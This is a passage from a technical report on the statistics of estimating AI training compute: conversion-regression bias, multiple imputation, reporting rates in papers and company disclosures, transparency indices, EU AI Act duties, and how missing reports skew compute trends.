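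The bias pulls estimates towards the average. *A Model-Based Approach to Climate Reconstruction Using Tree-Ring Data* (2015) explains that direct prediction therefore has the smaller average squared error only when the unknown value is near the average of the data used for the fit. The largest neural networks are far from that average. For EfficientNet-L2, the direct line through the ten networks predicts 37 gigaflops, and the inverted line predicts about 2,000. The actual figure is 1,040, so the inverted line is proportionally much closer, but one network cannot show which direction of fit is generally better for large models.

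### Trends in compute over time

Random conversion error does less harm when compute is on the vertical axis and publication date is on the horizontal axis. If the error is unrelated to the date, it makes the fitted slope less precise but does not bias it.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* finds that training compute grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude per year (interval 0.5 to 0.7) across 91 systems from 2012 to 2022. R² is 0.58, which implies that individual systems typically lie more than an order of magnitude from the fitted line. Adding independent errors with a spread of 0.4 orders of magnitude to every system would widen the interval by less than 10%.

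Errors that drift over time are more serious. A researcher who estimated the compute of open-weight models from parameter counts, assuming a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, would miss the 3.1-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found in that ratio. The missed growth is 0.49 orders of magnitude per year, nearly as much as the whole trend for 2012 to 2022. Using total parameters for mixture-of-experts models causes an error in the opposite direction. If these models became more common until a typical estimate was 20 times too high after ten years, the drift would add 0.13 orders of magnitude per year to the fitted trend.

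### How exponent errors grow in a forecast

Small errors in the exponent become large when researchers use it to forecast. If compute grows as performance to the power k, reducing the error rate from E₀ to E₁ multiplies compute by:

**(E₀ / E₁)^k**

Each additional unit of k multiplies the answer by the reduction factor, which is 2.3 for a drop from 11.5% to 5% and 11.5 for a drop to 1%.

| Exponent | Compute multiplier, 11.5% to 5% | Compute multiplier, 11.5% to 1% |
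|---|---|---|
| 7 (bottom of the 2020 interval) | 340 | 27 million |
| 9 (2020 estimate) | 1,800 | 3.5 billion |
| 12.1 (2022 estimate) | 24,000 | 6.8 trillion |
| 13.9 (top of the 2020 interval) | 107,000 | 550 trillion |

The difference between exponents of 9 and 12.1 is a factor of 13 for the nearer target and about 1,900 for the farther one. Inverting a conversion line could produce an error this large by itself. In the earlier table, an exponent of 9 becomes 12 when researchers convert half the models with an R² of 0.60.

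The assumed shape of the curve can matter even more. Thompson and colleagues treated a power law and an exponential as fitting the data about equally well. They forecast that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet would take 10¹⁹ gigaflops under the power law and 10²⁷ under the exponential.

These forecasts are now of historical interest. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues estimated that reaching 5% would take 10²⁸ FLOP and cost about $100 billion. Two years later, they lowered the forecast to 10²⁶ FLOP and about $1 billion. They had never expected anyone to pay these costs, and gave the figures to show how much efficiency would have to improve.

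The 2020 paper predicted that computational requirements would soon become prohibitive if trends continued, but developers kept scaling up. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took almost 400 times the roughly 10²³ FLOP that both versions of the paper assign to the best ImageNet systems of their time. Llama is a language model, so it does not test the ImageNet curve, but it does show that training budgets grew far beyond their 2020 level. Algorithms also improved, and six years of progress at the pace the authors estimated would be equivalent to a 100-fold increase in compute.

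### Why confidence intervals come out too narrow

Standard software treats converted figures the same as reported ones, so it takes the conversion line as exact, although researchers estimated that line from a limited number of models. If the line is too steep, the error affects every converted figure, so converting more models does not average it out.

For example, the eight-network line has a slope of 0.83, with a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.99. If every compute value in an error regression were converted from model size, the fitted exponent would be proportional to the conversion slope. An exponent estimated at 9 could then be anywhere from 7.3 to 10.7 because of uncertainty in the conversion slope alone, even with thousands of models in the regression.

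For the hardware regression in the 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues give a 95% interval of 9.5 to 12.3 for the exponent, about 13% either side of 10.8. That interval leaves out the much larger uncertainty in the slope of the 11-model conversion line, which most of the points depend on.

*Missing data in ecology* states that filling each gap with a single value tends to make standard errors too small, whatever the method. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues show, however, that the standard error of a slope can be too small or too large when regression predictions fill the gaps. The reported standard error still reflects some of the uncertainty, because scatter around the conversion line reappears as scatter around the final one. As a remedy, they suggest the bootstrap, which here means repeatedly resampling the models and redoing both the conversion and the final regression. For compute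 data, where few models report both parameter count and compute, the uncertainty of the conversion line is likely to dominate, and ignoring it makes intervals too narrow.

### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation deals with the problem by filling each gap many times with different plausible values. Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, set out the procedure for medical data. Applied to missing compute figures, it would work as follows:

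1. Take the models with known compute and regress its logarithm on size, date, type of network and error rate.
2. Shift the coefficients at random, by amounts that reflect their uncertainty. This gives one plausible conversion line.
3. For each model without a compute figure, draw a random value around that line's prediction, with the same scatter as the known models.
4. Run the final regression on the completed dataset, and record the slope and its standard error.
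5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to create M datasets. Austin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that M should be at least the percentage of cases with missing data, and note that 20 to 100 is now common.
6. Average the M slopes to get the final estimate.

The variance of that estimate has two parts. W is the average of the squared standard errors, and B is the variance of the slopes between datasets. Rubin's rules, named after the statistician who developed the method, combine them:

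**total variance = W + (1 + 1/M) × B**

Suppose 20 datasets give an average slope of −0.11, each slope has a standard error of 0.02, and the slopes differ between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.015. The variance within datasets, W, is 0.02² = 0.0004, and the variance between them, B, is 0.015² = 0.000225. The total variance is W + (1 + 1/20)B = 0.000636, which gives a standard error of 0.025. The 95% interval for the exponent (−1 divided by the slope) is 6.7 to 14.1 with one dataset and 6.3 to 16.5 with all 20. The first interval is narrower because it omits B, which can't be calculated from a single dataset.

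When missing compute is filled in with random draws, the draws must depend on the error rate as well as size, even though this may look circular because the final regression relates compute to the error rate. If the draws depended only on size, their random part would be unrelated to accuracy and would flatten the slope as classical error does. With an R² of 0.60 and half the models imputed, an exponent of 9 would become about 11. Including the error rate restores the relationship found in the models with known compute, and the random draws keep it from appearing stronger than it is.

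The rule is reversed for researchers who fill each gap with one fixed prediction. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues show that using the outcome, here the error rate, to make those predictions then biases the slope. The predictions have the same covariance with the error rate as the true values but a smaller variance, so the slope is too steep and the exponent too low.

Austin and colleagues also describe predictive mean matching, a variant for data whose residuals are not normal. It fills a gap with the actual value from a model chosen at random among those with similar predictions. This avoids unrealistic values, but it cannot produce a figure above the largest one in the data, so it is unsuitable for models larger than any with known compute.

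### What multiple imputation cannot repair

Multiple imputation accounts for uncertainty within the chosen conversion model, but it cannot correct a conversion model that is wrong. If all the AI models with known compute are dense, random draws around their line will overestimate the compute of mixture-of-experts models in every imputed dataset. The datasets will agree closely, so B will be small and the interval will be misleadingly narrow. Mistakes in the reported figures, such as multiply-adds recorded as FLOP, also carry over into the imputed ones.

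The standard procedure also assumes that values are missing at random. This assumption fails if developers' decisions to publish still depend on compute among models with the same size, date and other recorded characteristics. Austin and colleagues stress that no test on the data can distinguish the two situations, because the evidence would be in the missing values.

Researchers can still test how much such an error would matter. For errors that cannot be detected from the data, Keogh and White recommend sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under a range of assumed values. For compute data, researchers could multiply every imputed figure by three, then by ten, and refit the trend each time. If the slope hardly changes, the conclusion does not depend on the missing figures being typical.

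## Which papers and models report their compute?

Few developers state how many operations it took to train their models. Many more publish details that outsiders could use to estimate the total, such as the processors or the amount of training data. Reporting rates therefore depend on what a study counts as a report. One recent audit of open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, found no developer-reported total that met its standard, while another had an estimate for every model in its sample.

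### Benchmark papers up to 2022

For their 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues collected 785 models from 12 benchmark tasks. They could calculate the hardware burden for 114 and the total training operations for 91, with 11 models in both groups. The other 591 models, three quarters of the collection, had neither figure.

| Benchmark task | Models | Operations known | Hardware burden known | At least one known |
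|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 208 | 80 | 36 | 105 (50%) |
| Object detection (MS COCO) | 116 | 7 | 13 | 20 (17%) |
| Pose estimation (MPII) | 30 | 4 | 3 | 7 (23%) |
| Small-image classification (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100) and face detection (WIDER Face) | 186 | 0 | 1 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Image generation (CIFAR-10) | 35 | 0 | 4 | 4 (11%) |
| Four text tasks | 192 | 0 | 50 | 50 (26%) |
| Speech recognition | 18 | 0 | 7 | 7 (39%) |
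| Total | 785 | 91 | 114 | 194 (25%) |

Thompson and colleagues could establish operation counts for 38% of the ImageNet models but only 2% of the others, so a study that relies on these counts covers little besides image classification. They knew the hardware burden of a larger share of the text models (26%) than of the ImageNet models (17%). They found only one compute figure for the 186 models from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and WIDER Face, and dropped those benchmarks from their analysis.

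A paper with an empty entry may still have reported some of the information. Thompson and colleagues could calculate total operations only if a paper gave every term of the formula, so a paper that left out only the number of epochs would still count as missing.

### What authors told a survey

A paper may omit its computing equipment even though its authors know what they used. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied this omission in research on foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. They found 5,889 foundation model papers among the 34,828 papers that eight conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers and compared the answers with what the papers contained.

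| Information about graphics processors (GPUs) | Papers whose authors gave it in the survey | Missing from the paper | Present in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 288 | 172 (59.7%) | 116 (40.3%) |
| Type of GPU | 292 | 141 (48.3%) | 151 (51.7%) |
| Hours of use | 281 | 249 (88.6%) | 32 (11.4%) |

The table corrects an apparent mistake by Hao and colleagues, who describe 172, 141 and 249 as the numbers of papers that contained the information. Dividing these counts by the numbers of survey answers gives exactly the missing rates they report, 59.7%, 48.3% and 88.6%, so the counts must be of papers that lacked the information. The GPU data also support this correction, since subtracting 172 from the 288 survey answers leaves 116, the number of papers in which GPT-4o mini, the language model that Hao and colleagues used to search the texts, found a GPU count.

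Even when a paper states how many GPUs it used, its first author often remembers a different number. In 140 papers that allowed a comparison, 65 first authors (46%) recalled using more GPUs than the paper listed, 21 (15%) recalled fewer, and 54 (39%) gave the same number. (The study does not explain how it compared 140 papers when only 116 stated a number. The difference of 24 equals the number of surveyed papers that used other hardware, so the comparison may include those.) Some respondents explained that the extra GPUs ran experiments they had left out of the paper. Others had used several set-ups and described only the one behind most of their results. Estimates of training compute normally exclude such experiments, so the lower figure in a paper may be the right one for that purpose.

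Reporting rates in the full collection were much lower than in the survey. Hao and colleagues label these rates inconsistently too. They give 16.8% for GPU type and 24.7% for GPU memory in one sentence, but 16.5% for the number of GPUs and 24.2% for GPU type in a later one. The second version is more plausible, because authors in the survey also stated the type more often than the number.

Several things could explain why only about 24% of the full collection named a GPU, compared with 52% in the survey. The survey recruited volunteers through mailing lists and social media, and only 122 of their papers were in the conference collection. Many foundation-model papers test existing models over the internet and may need no GPUs of their own. GPT-4o mini also missed some reports, and its instructions listed only a few GPU types.

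### Language-processing papers from 2020 to 2025

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and better-validated study of papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP). It used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to search the full texts of 13,921 papers. In an initial test on 400 papers that the researchers had annotated by hand, DeepSeek-V3.2 found 95% of the GPU names, and 92% of the names it returned were correct. GPT-4o mini found only 84% in the same test, which suggests that extraction errors explain some of the low rates in the Hao study but not most of the gap.

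Chen and colleagues found that 49.6% of the papers named an identifiable GPU model and 38.5% also gave the number of GPUs. From 2020 to 2025, the share naming a model rose from about 30% to 57%, and the share that also gave the number rose from about 15% to 49%.

The processor-time method requires knowing how long the GPUs ran as well as which GPUs were used. Chen and colleagues took 240 papers that reported their GPUs, 15 from each combination of conference and year, and looked for any indication of how much the GPUs had been used. They accepted running times, numbers of runs and token counts. Only 92 papers (38%) gave any of these. If that share holds for the whole collection, about a fifth of NLP papers name a GPU and give some indication of its use. The indications were too varied to convert into GPU-hours without further assumptions.

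These percentages slightly overstate the problem, since some papers had no GPU use to report. When researchers query a commercial model, the computation runs on the provider's machines, and they usually cannot know how much it took. Chen and colleagues count such papers as not reporting, and caution against treating them as research that used no compute. The growing use of commercial models may also have held down the reporting rate in recent years.

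### Closed and open-weight systems

Conference papers include few of the largest training runs. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compiled a record of 62 prominent systems up to 12 August 2026 and checked which had a public figure for training compute:

| | Systems | With a compute figure | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 19 |
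| Total | 62 | 43 | 19 |

All the closed systems from 2026 in the sample lack a compute figure. Costa chose the systems for a planned analysis of compute and capability, and names four known releases that the sample omits. This is an audit sample, not a census, so 70% does not estimate the share of all closed models that lack a figure. But the difference between 0% and 70% is too large to come from which systems Costa happened to include, unless the selection favoured open models with known compute. This is possible because the planned analysis needed compute figures.

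The figures come mostly from Epoch AI and from Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's series. They include third-party estimates, so a complete record for open-weight models does not mean that their developers reported total compute.

Costa also looked for measurements by METR, which estimates how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. METR had measured 26 closed systems in the sample, including all 19 without a compute figure, and none of the 35 open-weight systems. Only seven systems had both a METR measurement and a compute figure, so a researcher can use only those seven to relate compute to this measure of capability.

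Costa concludes that the missing figures are "unlikely to be ignorable", because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open. Analysts can adjust for recorded characteristics such as date and openness only if they have comparable models with known compute, and this sample includes no closed systems from 2026 with known compute.

### Why open-weight models have estimates but few official totals

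In October 2026, Islam and Zaman audited what developers had disclosed about pretraining for 41 open models from 17 families (*What Carries Forward?*, 2026). Of these, 27 were open-weight models, and 14 also came with substantial access to training code and data. They used ChatGPT to help with the first round of scoring, and then both checked every decision against the sources.

| Requirement | Open-weight models meeting it (of 27) | Models with open code and data meeting it (of 14) |
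|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Type and number of processors | 9 | 10 |
| Organization supplying the computing power | 6 | 11 |
| Length of the training run and processor hours | 1 | 1 |
| Compute for the final training run | 0 | 2 |

Islam and Zaman thus credited no open-weight model with reporting its compute, although Costa had a compute figure for every open-weight model in a different but similar sample. The two results are compatible because anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public, and most developers also state the number of training tokens. Those two numbers are enough to estimate compute with the 6ND rule, even if the developer doesn't report it.

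The compute requirement is also strict, because a developer has to both state the compute and explain how it arrived at the figure. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 405B states a total that matches the 6ND estimate but does not describe a method, so Islam and Zaman scored it as zero. "None of 27" therefore counts only totals with a documented method, and does not mean that no developer published a total. Similarly, some reports gave processor hours but not the length of the run.

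Disclosure did not reliably improve from one release to the next. In 24 comparisons of successive releases, the overall score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. For the four compute requirements, Islam and Zaman counted six gains and ten losses. An unchanged score can hide such losses. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, both scored 17 out of 24, but the newer model gained credit for its hardware and lost credit for its total compute. (Morrison and colleagues published detailed processor hours for the same generation in a separate paper.)

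A loss here means only that the available documents for the later model did not meet the requirement. The developer may not have withdrawn anything, and older models have had more time to be documented. The sample probably also favours well-documented models, since nearly all the entries had to have a technical report.

### Company transparency scores

Islam and Zaman took their requirements from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their main models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Training compute was one of the topics on which companies were least transparent.

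The fall is partly because the index became harder to score well on. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the research team's own summary, explains that the team added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. The set of companies also changed. Of the nine companies that the team scored in both years, seven got lower scores in the second year and two got higher ones.

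At least one company stopped disclosing its compute. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024 but gave no compute figure in 2025, when it still had one of the three highest scores. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Several companies had used their 2024 reports to disclose their training FLOP and hardware for the first time, evidently because the team had asked them directly.

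Parameter counts are also becoming scarce. Six of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, earned no points for basic information about the model. One indicator in that group covers model size, architecture, and the types of input and output, so a company could score zero and still have disclosed the size. When the size is unknown, a regression from parameters to compute can't be used.

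### Advertising efficiency

Authors who design efficient networks have an obvious reason to publish operation counts. He et al., for example, reported that their 34-layer ResNet needed only 18% of the operations of VGG-19, an older network. If authors tend to report operation counts when they are low, the models with known compute will use less compute than the rest.

The benchmark data fit this motive, since 80 of the 91 known operation totals belong to ImageNet models, and designers of image networks often compete on efficiency. A simpler explanation fits equally well, which is that the totals are easy to find and quote because image networks usually process pictures of a standard size and software libraries list their operations. None of these studies compares the reporting rates of efficiency papers with those of other papers on the same benchmark, which would be necessary to separate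 the two explanations.

Efficiency claims may also be about the compute used to run a model rather than to train it. Thompson and colleagues point out that much of the work on compressing networks reduces only the compute needed to run a trained model. A paper on compression can therefore report a low operation count for a single pass while its training compute remains unknown.

In the survey of foundation-model authors, almost half recalled using more GPUs than their papers listed. They said they had left some experiments out, which explains the difference without assuming that they wanted to appear efficient.

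### Commercial secrecy

OpenAI stated this motive in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, where it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The gap between closed and open-weight systems in Costa's sample is what we would expect if other companies reason the same way.

In conference papers, however, companies report their equipment about as often as universities do. Chen and colleagues tested whether the type of organization predicted which papers named a GPU, after allowing for year, conference and topic. Papers with industry participation were 0.9 percentage points less likely to name one (95% interval for the difference: −4.5 to 2.7). They were 1.0 point more likely to give both the GPU model and the number of GPUs (interval: −2.5 to 4.5).

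This test leaves out 167 papers that used TPUs, Google's own processors, so it probably excludes some of the company research with the largest budgets. It also covers hardware rather than total compute. Within those limits, the result suggests that companies don't generally withhold hardware details, though they seem to be more guarded about the commercial models their business depends on.

In Chen and colleagues' study, year, conference, topic and organization together explained only about 8% of the variation in whether a paper named a GPU. Most of the variation therefore comes from factors the study did not measure, which could include the amount of compute used.

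Disclosure also varies with business strategy among model developers. Stanford CRFM reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for information on data, compute and other inputs. Corporate customers may demand such information, although four companies are too few for a firm conclusion. Developers that release their models' weights may still disclose little else. Among those that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

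Some companies may have little to gain from disclosure. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have no incentive to aim for a high one.

### Conference checklists

Several conferences ask authors about compute when they submit a paper. Hao and colleagues compared the forms:

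| Conference | What the author checklist asks about compute |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Type of processor and memory, compute for each run, estimated total, and whether the project used more than the paper reports |
| ICML | Amount of compute and type of resources |
| ICLR, COLM | Nothing specific, though authors may mention compute in an optional statement |
| ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, EACL | A shared checklist with more detailed questions on computing resources than the others |

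The NeurIPS questions would settle most of the problems in estimating training compute if every author answered them fully in the paper, but their effect has been modest. Thompson and colleagues noted in 2020 that few papers outside image classification gave enough information to analyse operations, although ICML and NeurIPS had already introduced checklists. *Please Report Your Compute* found that reporting was no better in the award-winning 2021 papers it examined.

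Later evidence on hardware reporting is more encouraging. Hao and colleagues observe that conferences with requirements to report compute tend to have higher reporting rates. They do not test whether other differences between the conferences, such as subject matter or typical experiment size, explain this. The share of NLP papers that name a GPU also nearly doubled in years when such checklists were in use, but the field changed in many other ways over the same period.

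A checklist alone does not determine what authors report. In Chen and colleagues' data, 55% of EMNLP papers and 50% of ACL papers named a GPU, but only 31% of NAACL papers did, although these NLP conferences now share a checklist. One of its questions covers parameters, computational budget and infrastructure together, so authors can answer it by pointing to a section that describes their GPUs but doesn't give total compute.

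Enforcement is probably weak as well. According to Hao and colleagues, the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR contain no specific instruction to consider computing resources, so authors who leave out their compute may face no consequences.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the compute and time they used for training. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, or to national authorities. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless they pose systemic risk. If a model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or its developer knows that it will, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks.

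Neither the Act nor the Commission's 2025 guidelines require developers to publish their training compute. The Act does require developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A model's inclusion on that list could be evidence that it had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but the list would not give the total, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

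Regulators may therefore hold much better data than independent researchers. The documentation duty began to apply to new models in August 2025, yet Costa found no public compute figure for any of the selected closed systems from 2026. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher in the transparency index than non-signatories. According to Wan and colleagues, most of that difference came from information about how people use the models, such as usage policies, rather than information about training resources.

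## In which direction does missing reporting push a trend?

Missing figures bias a compute trend only if the unreported models differ from the reported ones. Let u be the share of models without a reported figure, and d the average log compute of the unreported models minus that of the reported ones. Then:

**true average = reported average + u × d**

If developers tend to withhold figures for large models, d is positive and the reported average is too low. The slope is wrong only if u × d changes from year to year. Suppose d is 1, so unreported models typically use ten times as much compute, and 40% of models are unreported every year. The reported trend is then too low by 0.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 2.5, but its slope is right. If the unreported share instead rises from 10% to 60% over five years, the shortfall grows from 0.1 to 0.6, and the reported slope is too low by 0.1 orders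 of magnitude a year.

Improvements in reporting can distort a trend too. Among language-processing papers that gave both the type and number of their graphics processors, Chen and colleagues found that median peak capacity rose about 14-fold from 2020 to 2025. The share of papers giving both details rose from about 15% to 49% over the same years. If the other papers typically used a third of the capacity, the formula puts growth across all papers at about 20-fold. If they used three times as much, it was only about 9-fold. (Both figures treat the median as an average of logarithms and assume that every paper used such processors.)

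### Kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify gaps in data by what determines whether a value is missing. The classification goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which set out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps. The definitions below follow the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*.

| Kind | What determines the chance that a figure is missing | Example with compute |
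|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing in the data: the chance is the same for every model | A database team runs out of time after entering a random half of its papers |
| Missing at random | Only recorded characteristics | Companies publish fewer figures for closed models, but among closed models from one year they omit large and small figures equally often |
| Missing not at random | The missing value itself, even after allowing for recorded characteristics | Among closed models from one year, companies withhold the largest figures |

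Compute figures that are "missing at random" can still bias a trend. If closed models use more compute and fewer of them have figures each year, a simple trend through the reported models is too flat. An analyst can correct this by accounting for openness, but that correction is impossible if the figures are missing not at random.

In Costa's audit, disclosure depended on openness, developer and date. All three are recorded, so this pattern alone would be compatible with figures missing at random. The reported data cannot show whether companies also withhold figures because the figures are large.

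The effect of missing reports on a slope also depends on whether compute is the outcome or the predictor. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, explain the difference with a regression of income on education. If the sample leaves out everyone who earns more than $15,000, the slope is too flat, because the highly educated people who remain have unusually low incomes for their education. If the sample instead leaves out people with a lot of education, the slope is still correct, provided the true relationship is a straight line.

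In a chart of compute over time, compute is the outcome, so missing large models can bias the slope. Thompson and colleagues instead use compute to predict error rate, so missing large models would not bias their slope if the true relationship is linear and whether a model is missing depends only on its compute. But if authors publish only when their error rate is low enough, the slope will be too flat and the exponent too high.

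### A fixed reporting ceiling

Suppose that log compute is normally distributed within each year, with a spread of one order of magnitude, and that its average grows by 0.6 a year, or about 4 times. Developers report every model below a fixed level c and none above it. The reported models then follow a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its upper end cut off. If μ is the true average and σ the spread:

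**reported average = μ − σ × φ(a) / Φ(a), where a = (c − μ) / σ**

Here a is the distance from the average up to the ceiling, measured in standard deviations. φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of a, which is also the share of models that developers report.

In the first year, the true average is 2 below the ceiling, so a is 2. φ(2) is 0.054 and Φ(2) is 0.977, so the reported average is 0.055 too low. Three years later, the true average is 0.2 below the ceiling. φ(0.2) is 0.391 and Φ(0.2) is 0.579, so the reported average is 0.675 too low.

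| Years since start | True average, relative to c | Share unreported | Reported average, relative to c | Spread of reported models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 2% | −2.06 | 0.94 |
| 1 | −1.4 | 8% | −1.56 | 0.86 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 21% | −1.17 | 0.76 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 42% | −0.88 | 0.64 |

The reported average rises by 1.18 in three years, or 0.39 a year, so compute appears to grow about 2.5 times a year instead of 4. It appears to double about every nine months, when it actually doubles every six. If the same trend continued for two more years, the reported average would grow by only 0.18 a year, and 84% of new models would be unreported. A chart of the reported models would then seem to show compute levelling off, even though it was still growing at the same rate.

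A ceiling flattens the trend of the reported models and also narrows their spread, so a narrowing spread in the last column may be a warning sign. This is weak evidence by itself, because the spread could also narrow if developers' budgets became more alike.

The ceiling flattens the trend because it stays fixed while compute rises. If developers instead withheld figures for any model more than 0.5 above the current year's average, they would leave 31% of models unreported every year. The reported average would always be too low by 0.51, a factor of about 3, but its slope would be the correct 0.6.

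In practice, developers don't stop reporting at a sharp cut-off, but a gradual change in reporting has a similar effect. Suppose developers always report 80% of the smaller half of each year's models, while the share they report of the larger half falls from 80% to 20% over three years. The reported average starts correct and ends 0.48 too low, so the measured growth is 0.44 a year. If reporting of the larger half rose from 20% to 80% instead, the measured growth would be 0.76 a year.

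### Missing small models

Databases of notable models leave out many small ones. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) describe this gap in Epoch AI's database, which they used to forecast how many models would exceed regulatory compute thresholds. Models qualify for the database through citations, training cost, number of users, record performance or historical importance. In 2023, when the largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, most models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP probably met at least one criterion, but models trained with around 10²² FLOP were far less likely to.

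Leaving out small models raises the reported average, but it can also flatten the trend. A fixed floor can therefore bias growth downward, as a fixed ceiling does. If the true average starts 0.2 above the floor and is 2 above it three years later, the measured growth is again 0.39 a year instead of 0.6, because the floor removes many early models and few later ones. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports a similar effect. One of the selection rules it tested chose models by their distance from the compute trend. This rule imposed an "artificially flat floor", left out many early models, and gave a flatter cost trend than the other rules.

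A floor that rises faster than compute makes the trend too steep. This could happen if database editors became stricter as the number of models grew. If the floor started 2 orders of magnitude below the true average and was only 0.2 below it three years later, the measured growth would be 0.81 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 6.4.

A lower cutoff on compute biases the trend little if it rises at the same rate as the trend. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* excludes models that are more than two standard deviations below others published within a year and a half. If the distribution is normal, this raises the average by about 0.06 standard deviations and does not change the slope.

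### Over-represented efficient models

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns that authors can misrepresent a model's efficiency, perhaps without realizing it, by reporting only the measures that favour it. Operation counts were the most common measure, particularly in computer vision. Selective reporting of low counts also makes the slope too low if efficient designs are a growing share of the reported models. For example, suppose efficient networks need 1.5 orders of magnitude less compute than others and are always 20% of all models, but their share of the reported models rises from 20% to 50% over five years. The measured growth would then be too low by 0.09 orders of magnitude a year.

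The choice of models can greatly change the estimated trend even when every operation count is known. Desislavov and colleagues fitted one line to the most accurate image network of each year and another to all the networks in their collection, and the second line rose more slowly. In their data, operations per pass grew from 1.42 gigaflops for AlexNet in 2012 to 1,040 gigaflops for the most accurate network of 2021, or about 2.1 times a year. But an efficient network from 2019 needed only 1.40 gigaflops and was much more accurate than AlexNet, so comparing just those two would show no growth in operations.

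### Samples of record-setters

Researchers often study only the models that set records, in compute or in accuracy. Such a sample describes the frontier, which can grow at a different rate from the average. The largest of 10 values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 lies 2.51 above it. If developers release 10 models in one year and 100 a year five years later, the annual record rises by 0.97 standard deviations more than the average does over those five years. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude and the average grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, the record grows by 0.79 orders of magnitude a year, or about 6 times.

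This figure is correct for the frontier but wrong for ordinary models. Accuracy records add a further problem, because accuracy depends on more than compute. A model with an unusually good design may set a record using less compute than its rivals.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* argues for selecting models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out, because gaps in the data on smaller models cannot affect which models are selected, as they can under rules based on percentiles or distance from the trend. It finds similar growth with the top 3, 5 and 20. However, all these samples include only models with known compute. If the companies with the largest training runs stop publishing details about them, smaller models will fill the top ten, and changing the number selected may not reveal the problem.

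### The second selection, inside a conversion regression

Converting parameter counts into compute reduces the number of missing models. In a related approach, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses two methods of estimating training compute to include models that a single method would miss. It describes the remaining selection bias as probably small but of unclear importance.

A conversion regression also introduces a selection problem, because the line is fitted to models with reported compute and then applied to models without it. This works if compute is missing at random once size is known, so that the two groups have the same average compute at any given size. The estimates aren't biased just because compute is reported less often for large models, as long as the relationship between size and compute is a straight line and reporting depends only on size.

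The method fails if authors' decisions to report compute depend on how much a network needs for its size. Suppose the residuals are normal, with the 0.45 spread around the ten-network line, and authors publish operation counts only for networks that need less than the average for their size. The reported networks then lie 0.36 below the true line on average, so the fitted line is too low. The unreported networks lie 0.36 above the true line on average, so their estimates are 0.72 too low on average, a factor of about 5. The fit would also look better than it should, because the reported networks have less scatter than the full set.

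A ceiling on reported compute causes a different error, which is worst for the largest models. Suppose true compute is proportional to size, with the same spread of 0.45 orders of magnitude, and developers report nothing above c. The ceiling hardly matters for models whose size implies average compute one order of magnitude below c. For models whose size implies average compute of c, the reported average is 0.36 orders of magnitude too low. A line through these two averages has a slope of 0.66 instead of 1. Its estimate for models whose size implies ten times c is about a fifth of the true value.

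Emissions estimates have the same problem. Wang and colleagues filled gaps in developers' partial disclosures using patterns observed in the best-documented models. This assumes that developers who disclose little train their models in much the same way as those who disclose more. The two groups may differ considerably, since developers fill in Hugging Face's carbon emissions field for less than 0.2% of its repositories.

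### Reweighting by the chance of reporting

An analyst who knows which kinds of models are under-reported can give more weight to the reported models of those kinds. If a quarter of the models in a group have reported figures, each of those counts four times, once for itself and three times for the missing models. In general, the weight is one divided by the chance that a model in the group has a reported figure.

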